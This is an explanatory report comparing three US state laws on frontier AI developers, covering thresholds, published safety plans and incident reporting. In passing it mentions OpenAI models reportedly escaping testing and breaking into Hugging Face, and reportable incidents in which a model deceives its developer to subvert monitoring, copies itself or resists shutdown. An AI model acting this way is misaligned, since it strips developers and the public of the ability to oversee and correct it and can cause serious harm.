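# Utah's HB 286 compared with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

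## What are the three measures, and which companies do they cover?

Three US states have written closely related rules for the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Utah's House Bill 286 (HB 286) failed in March 2026, weeks after the White House opposed it in a memo. Each measure requires the biggest developers to publish how they guard against catastrophes and to report certain dangerous events to a state office, with fines for violations. None requires state approval before a model is released.

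Congress has passed no comparable law. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, names only the European Union, California and New York as regulating the development of frontier models. Illinois has also enacted a law of this type, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

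### How the texts came about

California's law grew out of SB 1047, a bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. Its supporters warned that AI could spread weapons of mass destruction and dangerous hacking abilities, and argued that California should act if Congress would not. One of the bill's most disputed parts was a new legal liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled critical harms. In his veto message, which California State Assembly staff later quoted, Newsom asked for rules that are based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities are heading and can keep pace with the technology.

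Newsom then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to work out what such rules might look like. The panel circulated a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. Its approach is known as "trust but verify". As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, the companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The approach is partly meant to gather evidence for later policy, since legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public unprotected.

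Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he announced amendments that incorporated the panel's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the result on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California State Assembly's analysis describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", which seems fair because it drops SB 1047's liability for harm. OpenAI opposed even this version. By August 2026, after its own models had escaped testing and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

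New York started from a stricter text. In June 2025, the legislature passed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with Senator Andrew Gounardes as lead sponsor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December only after legislative leaders had agreed to a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that changes a newly signed law on terms settled with the governor. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written for developers in early January, therefore analysed the agreed terms instead of the signed wording. The replacement, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), reached the Senate on 8 January, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. It repealed the whole 2025 article and put a new one in its place.

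The amendment to New York's RAISE Act dropped the 2025 text's definition of covered companies, which was based on spending. Under that text, a frontier model had to have used more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, calculated at average US cloud prices. A model also qualified if it was made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the knowledge or output of a larger one, and the computing cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

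Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, lists three changes: the switch from computing costs to revenue, the lower penalties and the later start. A fourth change looks at least as important. Under the 2025 text, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and it had to put appropriate safeguards in place against such a risk, but the final act omits both provisions. The deployment ban was the only rule in any of the signed texts that could have made a release unlawful because the model itself was too dangerous.

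An earlier 2025 draft in the New York State Senate would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Legislators removed both provisions before the June vote, not through the later chapter amendment. The March changes loosened parts of the act, but they also broadened the definition of "critical harm" from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, following California.

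Utah's bill was the last of the three and the only one with a Republican chief sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia. The first text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) is dated 19 January. Eight days later, a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed a first substitute by eight votes to none, with two members not voting. The substitute is nearly the same bill. Its main addition is a restricted account to hold penalties and settlements, from which lawmakers could pay for the attorney general's investigations, expert witnesses and equipment. The substitute would have taken effect on 6 May 2026, but the legislative tracker BillTrack50 shows that on 6 March the House filed it among the bills not passed.

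### How much of the wording is California's

Long stretches of New York's final act, including parts of the preamble, follow SB 53 sentence by sentence. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the official text of SB 53, opens with findings that list "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a natural concern in California, among the benefits of AI. New York's findings include the same phrase. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act uses California's language for both the published safety document and the report that accompanies a new model.

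Utah's drafters reworked the sentences into their own state's style and added a part on children that the other two lack, but the borrowing is still plain. All three texts define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. All three define model weights as the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Whoever copies the weights has the model, which is why theft of weights matters so much in these laws. All three also require a document setting out the company's "technical and organizational" protocols for catastrophic risk, with the same ten topics in the same order. California and New York call this document a "frontier AI framework" and Utah calls it a "public safety plan"; this report uses "safety plan" for both.

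Two more terms appear in all three texts. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it, so the texts deal with internal use separately. A "critical safety incident" is an event that developers must report to the state, such as certain thefts of model weights or losses of control, though each text lists different events.

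### Who counts as a frontier developer

Coverage turns on two numbers, one for the model and one for the company.

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of Nvidia's widely used H100, would need 116 days at full speed to do that many, and real training runs fall well short of full speed. Outsiders often estimate a model's training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters active at each step and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with a trillion active parameters exceeds the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens.

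The computing total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a model that starts just under the threshold can cross it through updates.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. In California and New York, the developer itself must have used, or intend to use, 10^26 operations' worth of computing. Utah's definition is likewise based on the computing that the developer has used or started to use. Under this wording, a firm that lightly adjusts someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. Nor does a firm that distils a small model from a large one, unless its own training passes the threshold. New York's 2025 clause on distillation would have covered some of those firms, but the March 2026 amendments removed it along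 with the cost floor, as the Center for Data Innovation points out.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small frontier developer counts as large if its group's combined revenue exceeds the threshold. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes "large" only in 2027.

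The two numbers create two tiers. Large frontier developers have all the duties, and smaller ones have only a few. In California and New York, smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Utah's bill barred smaller developers only from making such statements and from punishing or silencing whistleblowers. It required publication and incident reports only from large developers.

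SB 53 does not provide for a public list of covered companies, and developers often don't disclose how much computation they use for training, so identifying the companies requires some inference. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and "a handful of others". All four named companies are well over the revenue threshold, Google DeepMind through its parent company. Other companies are less certain. When the research group Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' computing threshold, the developers it checked included Microsoft, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance have enough revenue to be covered, so their coverage depends on whether they have ever started a large enough training run.

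Third Way includes V4, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in a list of frontier models, using the term in its everyday sense of roughly the most capable models. The statutes define frontier models only by the computation used to train them, and an efficient developer can produce a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. If DeepSeek did cross that threshold, nothing in the three texts would exempt it for being foreign. Nearly all other businesses fall below the threshold, including those that license a covered company's model and build products on it. The middle tier, companies past 10^26 operations with less than $500 million in revenue, is probably small, since a training run on that scale is expensive and mostly start-ups with generous investors could pay for one before earning much.

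New York's act requires large frontier developers to file a statement with the state, and the office in charge must publish the names of those that have filed. That list should soon remove some of the guesswork about which companies are covered.

A company can calculate in advance whether a model will cross a threshold set in operations, but such a threshold is a poor measure of danger. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, a broad threshold burdens fairly benign models, while a narrow one misses risky ones. California's legislators wrote in their findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department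 can only make recommendations, and changing the thresholds requires a new law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

### What "catastrophic risk" means

Most of the duties concern one kind of danger, and the definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. California and New York use identical wording. A catastrophic risk exists only if every part of the following holds:

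- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. Harm before release can therefore count.
- The developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
- The harm is large enough: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage to property, including its loss, exceeds $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.
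- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

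The definition of catastrophic risk has three exclusions. The first is information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a chatbot repeating a recipe that anyone can find in a library does not count as a catastrophic risk. The second is lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

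The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as a million small frauds. The oversight condition matters even more. A criminal who directs a model step by step through a billion-dollar cyberattack supplies the human oversight himself, so his attack seems to fall outside the definition unless the model also escapes someone's control. The weapons branch has no such condition, so it can apply even when a human is in charge throughout.

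Utah kept this structure with a few changes of wording. Its weapons branch says "providing assistance" where the other two say "expert-level assistance". This is broader on paper because basic help would qualify, but the help must still contribute materially to a mass-casualty event, and the exclusion for public information still applies. Utah also tied the listed crimes to its own criminal law. Its thresholds are "at least" 10^26 operations and $500 million, while California and New York require more than those amounts, a difference that would matter only to a company exactly at a threshold.

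HB 286's larger departure from the other two measures was to cover "child safety risk" as well as catastrophic risk. Child safety risk concerns harm to minors from a covered chatbot, which is a conversational service with at least one million monthly users that minors are likely to use. This part of the bill would have covered more products from the same few companies, because it applied to any foundation model that a large frontier developer ran in such a chatbot, including models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

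### Exemptions and territorial reach

Utah and New York both exempt university research. Utah exempts an accredited college or university to the extent that it develops or uses frontier models "exclusively for academic research purposes". New York exempts accredited institutions to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, but only if they are in New York State. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power for research. California's SB 53 has no academic exemption, which matters little in practice as long as universities can't afford to train models at this scale.

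The measures differ more in their geographic reach. New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. A chatbot sold nationwide would almost certainly be covered, but a model that a San Francisco company trains and uses only inside its California offices might not be, and such unreleased models are among those the laws are meant to address. SB 53 has no territorial limit, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it may therefore reach developers outside California. HB 286 had no such limit either, so on its face it would have applied to companies with no office in Utah.

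| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Signed, not yet in force | Failed |
| Main dates | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025; replaced 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | First text 19 January 2026; filed as not passed 6 March 2026 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
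| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of at least $500 million |
| Academic exemption | None | Universities in the state; Empire AI | Universities, for research only |
| Territorial limit | None stated | Models developed, deployed or operating in the state | None stated |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |

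## What must developers publish about their safety practices?

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety plan on its website. New York's act and Utah's bill contain the same phrase. The plan covers only catastrophic risk, though Utah's bill adds a separate child protection plan for companies that run large chatbots. Companies must also publish further documents each time they release a new frontier model.

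### The ten topics of a safety plan

The company must describe how it deals with:

1. Standards: how it builds national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the plan.
2. Capability thresholds: how it defines the level of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it tests whether a model has reached that level.
3. Mitigations: how it applies safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers, in response to those tests.
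4. Review before deployment: how it weighs the test results and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company.
5. Outside assessors: how it uses third parties to judge the risks and to check whether the safeguards work.
6. Updates: what prompts it to revise the plan, and how much change to a model calls for new release documents.
7. Security of model weights: how it stops outsiders and its own staff from altering or stealing the weights of unreleased models.
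8. Incident response: how it spots critical safety incidents and what it does about them.
9. Internal governance: which arrangements inside the company make sure that people carry out the plan.
10. Internal use: how it manages catastrophic risk from models that it runs itself, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

Companies must publish release documents for each new or "substantially modified" model. The sixth topic gives them some say over when this requirement applies, since each company explains in its own safety plan how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Because of the tenth topic, the safety plan is the only public document that must cover models the company has not released to customers.

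### What the wording requires

The three texts use different verbs for what the developer's plan must describe. California's SB 53 requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" the ten topics. The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires a plan that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Utah's HB 286 also called for detail, but instead of one general verb it used a specific phrase for each item, such as "applies mitigations" or "uses third parties".

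The difference matters for a company that never hires outside assessors. It could probably satisfy SB 53 by writing that its approach is to rely on its own staff. That answer looks inadequate under Utah's wording, because a company cannot describe in detail how it uses third parties if it uses none. New York's wording falls somewhere in between. A court might read less into these verbs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's safety plan under SB 53, has a single paragraph on the subject, which states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and gives examples of the forms that input could take. The paragraph does not commit OpenAI to outside assessment of any particular model. It seems passable as a description of an approach but thin as a detailed account of how OpenAI handles outside assessment, and from January 2027 OpenAI will also have to meet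 New York's wording.

All three texts require developers to comply with the safety plans they publish. Companies have published such plans voluntarily since 2023, but a company that broke its own plan risked little more than embarrassment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both list failure to comply with the plan as grounds for a civil penalty. A company could be penalised, for example, if it released a model above a certain threshold without a safeguard that its plan required. Utah's bill reached the same result by penalising any violation of the part of the code that contained this duty. The attorney general would have to prove that the company had not followed its plan, but nothing in the texts also requires proof that the release hurt anyone.

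Such a gap is easy to prove only if the promise is clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what would violate a company's own plan. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, it would be hard to show that it violated its plan by not pausing.

None of the three texts sets a minimum standard of safety. In all three, the thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". No provision limits how capable a model may be, specifies which tests or safeguards a company must use, or sets how likely a disaster has to be before a release becomes unacceptable. A company could in theory publish a detailed plan with thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. The first topic refers to outside standards, but the company only has to describe how it incorporates them. The California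 Legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The duty to comply and the missing minimum together give companies a reason to promise little, because each added promise gives the attorney general more to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by keeping two documents. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", as its plan for California. It also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. The penalty for breaking one's own plan most naturally applies to the document the company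 has named as its plan, so it may not cover the more ambitious promises.

### Reviews and revisions

California and New York require a company to review its plan at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that leads to no changes is enough. Utah's bill would not have required a yearly review, only that the plan explain how and when the company would revisit it.

A legal minimum can also lead a developer to weaken a stronger commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers change their safety frameworks, gives an example from Microsoft. In 2025 Microsoft committed to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. The February 2026 version changed the interval to twelve months, which its list of changes described as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". California's law and the European Union's code of practice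 for general-purpose AI both use a twelve-month interval, so Microsoft could have been following either.

All three texts require a company that makes a "material modification" to publish the new plan, with a justification, within 30 days. None defines "material". The 30 days run from the change itself, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser threshold, and publish the new plan and its justification weeks later. It would still have to publish its risk summaries when it released the model, and an alert reader might notice from them that the plan had changed.

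### Documents due at a model's release

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must contain seven basic facts: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page even if the law didn't require it.

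Large frontier developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their safety plan, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the plan for this model. The disclosure about third-party evaluators does not oblige a company to use them. It could lawfully report that none took part, though that would be uncomfortable to publish. The summary of other steps helps anyone checking compliance, because the company must connect its general plan to a particular release.

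A company may include all this in a longer document such as a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that many developers already publish with a new model. California's law also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures. New York left that sentence out, which makes little difference because the sentence was never binding.

Utah's bill required developers to publish less, but earlier. Smaller developers did not have to publish anything. Large developers had to publish the same four risk summaries but none of the basic facts, and they had to do so before deploying the model, not at the same time. The bill did not specify how long before, so an hour would apparently have been enough. It also required corresponding summaries on child safety for models used in large chatbots.

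None of these documents covers a model that a company uses only internally. Large developers must instead send the state confidential summaries of the risks from that use.

### False statements and redactions

All three texts bar any frontier developer, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. They also bar large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are carrying out and complying with their published plans. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

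This ban isn't limited to the plan or other official filings, and could cover a press release or blog post. It also partly closes the gap created when a developer keeps a safety framework separate from its plan. OpenAI may be free to depart from its Preparedness Framework without breaching its SB 53 plan, but it would still violate the ban if it misled the public about how it was managing catastrophic risk under that framework.

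Utah's bill extended the ban to omissions and to child safety risks. If a company announced that its new model had passed a test for help with biological weapons but left out a second test that the model had failed, the attorney general in California or New York would have to argue that the announcement was misleading as a whole. In Utah, the omission itself could have been a violation if it was material. Utah's good-faith exception covers "a statement" but does not mention omissions, so a company that made an honest mistake might have had a weaker defence if it left something out than if it said something untrue.

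The rules on redaction are almost identical. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Trade secrets are the broadest of these grounds, because test methods and results can be commercially valuable. The redaction rules do not require the developer to show the full version to anyone. That version would be useful mainly if the attorney general sued and a court had to decide whether a redaction had been necessary.

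### What companies published under SB 53

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, released on 19 December 2025, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control, with risk tiers for judging models in each area. xAI (2025) followed on 30 December with a framework that it says complies with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) released its plan on 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, and described it as an explanation of how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, though its voluntary framework had been public throughout.

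Other developers revised their existing frameworks, Microsoft in February 2026 and Google DeepMind and Meta in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concentrates on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's accompanying post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the update more rigorous and announced a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark, the kind of release document the law is meant to produce. Zhu's count of the changes mostly supports Meta's description. Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13 and weakened 11. However, one of the weakened commitments was central. Meta used to bar the release of a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and it now permits release if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

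OpenAI's plan gives an idea of how specific these documents are. It sorts models into three tiers for each main risk. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the third tier if it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice with basic training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. An outside expert could argue about whether a particular model meets these descriptions. OpenAI also commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced that risk sufficiently.

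The weak point is the word "acceptable", for which OpenAI gives no figure. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. It has not worked out tiers for harmful manipulation, a category from the European code that California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention. The plan covers internal use "in some cases" and "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". California's tenth topic is broader, covering all catastrophic risk from internal use and naming the circumvention of oversight as one example.

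### How good are the plans?

No study has yet scored the SB 53 plans as a group against the ten topics, but two studies of safety frameworks more broadly are similar enough to be useful.

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published by late 2025. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

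These percentages don't measure legal compliance, since the frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect. The researchers acknowledge that a standard borrowed from nuclear power is hard for a young industry to meet. They also scored whether a commitment appeared in the document, not whether the company kept it. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. For governance alone, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. A good part of the shortfall therefore consists of practices that some competitor had already committed to, so immature science cannot explain that part.

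A September 2026 study by Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks across twelve revisions. For each commitment, Zhu checked whether the new version had changed it materially, for example by altering a threshold or turning "will" into "may". Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and assessed whether someone reading only that account would learn what had changed and in which direction.

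In the eight revisions that companies published with an account of what had changed, they made 392 material changes and failed to identify 252 of them (64%) clearly. For 134 of those, the account named the general subject but didn't make clear what had changed. For instance, Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it had deleted a numerical example from one of them (AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate) and left the vaguer phrase "historical rates". The accounts gave no indication of the other 118 changes, which were 30% of all material changes.

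Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. But there is no real difference when counting only the changes they didn't mention at all, where the rates are 33% and 30%. Companies seem to report weakened commitments vaguely more often than they omit them.

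The coding also warrants some caution, because Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the material independently. The models had the most trouble telling clear announcements from vague ones, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

Companies failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions made before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% in the five made after. That is too few revisions to show that the law made no difference, and for Anthropic the study traced the voluntary policy rather than the company's SB 53 plan. Still, the result fits the wording of the law, which requires a company to publish a justification for changing its plan. A company can give one without listing what it changed.

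xAI's record raises a harder question. It revised its framework on 30 June 2026, and Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened or removed a commitment. One replaced a numerical limit, that the model should be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a particular test, with general language about acceptable risk. Zhu found no published account of the revision. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days, and xAI had itself described the previous version as its compliance document. Zhu judged changes commitment by commitment, while the statute speaks of a material modification to the framework as a whole, but 44 changes would be hard to dismiss as immaterial.

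### The objection that companies set their own test

An obvious objection to these requirements is that companies set the standards by which they are then judged. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement. It concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas the law "merely provides disclosure of intent".

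A company that departs from its disclosed intent can face a penalty under the statute, and the law's defenders rely heavily on this point. Anthropic argued in December 2025 that once the law had formalised the industry's voluntary practices, companies could not abandon them "quietly" as models became more capable or competition grew. Anthropic also favours flexible rules because it thinks specific technical requirements may soon stop making sense.

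Events since then support a narrow version of the claim. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. It did so openly, explaining the decision at length. SB 53 did not prevent this, and would not have done so even if the commitment had been in Anthropic's compliance framework, because a company may amend its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. The law binds a company to its framework only until the company changes it. The public record of changes can also be incomplete. Anthropic had issued four versions of its compliance framework by July 2026, with a changelog, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so readers had no way to check the changelog's description of the changes.

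The other half of the defence is that ten common topics make the plans comparable, but the evidence for this is mixed. California's legislators wanted "standardized" reporting, but the law prescribes no format, no shared scale of risk and no common tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often they require evaluations and how much margin they leave between a test result and a danger level. One company's second tier therefore can't be directly compared with another's. Still, Stelling and colleagues compared twelve such documents line by line and showed which companies lacked commitments that their rivals had made. A legal duty to publish allows this kind of pressure to continue and extends it to any large developer that would rather not take part.

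The office that will administer New York's RAISE Act may add publication requirements by regulation if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. For example, it could require companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it, as Zhu proposes. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

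## Which incidents and risks must be reported to the state?

Developers publish their safety plans and release documents, but they must also send some information to a state office, mostly in confidence. They must report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also regularly summarise the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. In California, both the reports and the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the office's web page on the scheme, links to a confidential portal for filing them.

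### What counts as a critical safety incident

The Utah, California and New York texts each list four kinds of incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the RAISE Act's original wording, repeats California's list almost word for word. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Utah's substitute bill kept the four kinds but made two of them much broader.

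| Kind of incident | California and New York | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration (copying out) that results in death or bodily injury | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration, or inadvertent release, with or without harm |
| Catastrophe | Harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, resulting from a catastrophic risk that materialises |
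| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | The same, or loss of control that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

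In California and New York, one minor bodily injury is enough to make an incident reportable under the items on model weights and loss of control, but financial loss alone is not. For example, if a company lost control of a model that then destroyed $900 million worth of other firms' data, the item on loss of control would not apply, and the damage would fall short of the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

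The injury condition fits stolen weights badly because copying a file does not itself injure anyone. The duty to report arises only if someone uses the copy to injure a person and the developer learns of the injury and connects it to the theft, which might happen months later or never. Utah's version requires no harm, so it would have covered a mistaken upload to a public website and even an employee opening the weights without permission.

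SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a second, broader definition that also covers a breach of the weights leading to property damage or loss. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not expand what the company must report.

Utah's wording on catastrophes is narrower than California's and New York's, which refers to "harm" from a catastrophic risk without giving a number. A lawyer could argue that their wording covers an attempted mass poisoning that injured ten people, since the risk was catastrophic even if the result was not. Utah's bill ruled out that argument by repeating the thresholds for deaths and damage.

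None of the texts defines "loss of control". The phrase clearly covers a model that copies itself to outside computers and resists shutdown. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) that ignores one instruction to stop and obeys the next. In California and New York, this uncertainty matters only once someone has been hurt. It would have mattered more often in Utah, where the company would also have had to decide whether an episode that hurt no one demonstrated materially increased risk.

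The item on deception is the only one in the California and New York laws that can plainly apply before anyone suffers harm. It has an exception for evaluations because developers often run tests that try to get a model to deceive them, and a test that worked as planned could otherwise produce a reportable incident. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", not everything that happens during testing.

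### Deadlines

| | California | New York | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | Discovering the incident |
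| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

If engineers find clear evidence of an incident on 1 March, New York's deadline falls on 4 March and California's and Utah's fall on 16 March. When the reporting period starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. SB 53 does not specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when an engineer sees strange logs or when its lawyers decide that the event meets the definition. New York's reference to a reasonable belief makes it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. This assumes that the earlier of the act's two starting points governs, which the act does not state.

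The 24-hour report goes to the police or another public safety agency suited to the emergency, not necessarily to the office that handles AI. In California and New York, it is required only for a critical safety incident, and a theft of model weights counts as one only after someone is hurt. If a developer learned that a terrorist group had stolen its model and was about to use it, neither act would require it to warn anyone within 24 hours. Under Utah's bill, the theft itself would have been an incident, so the 24-hour deadline would have applied as soon as the developer discovered the danger.

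California and New York require little detail in incident reports. Their reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer may, but need not, amend its report if it learns more later. Utah's bill left the form to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The bill also required large developers to report child safety incidents within 15 days.

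Arnold and Llerena argue that such a short report would leave out most of what officials need, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the model had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. New York's office could fill some of this gap by using its power to add requirements, which expressly covers information after an incident.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

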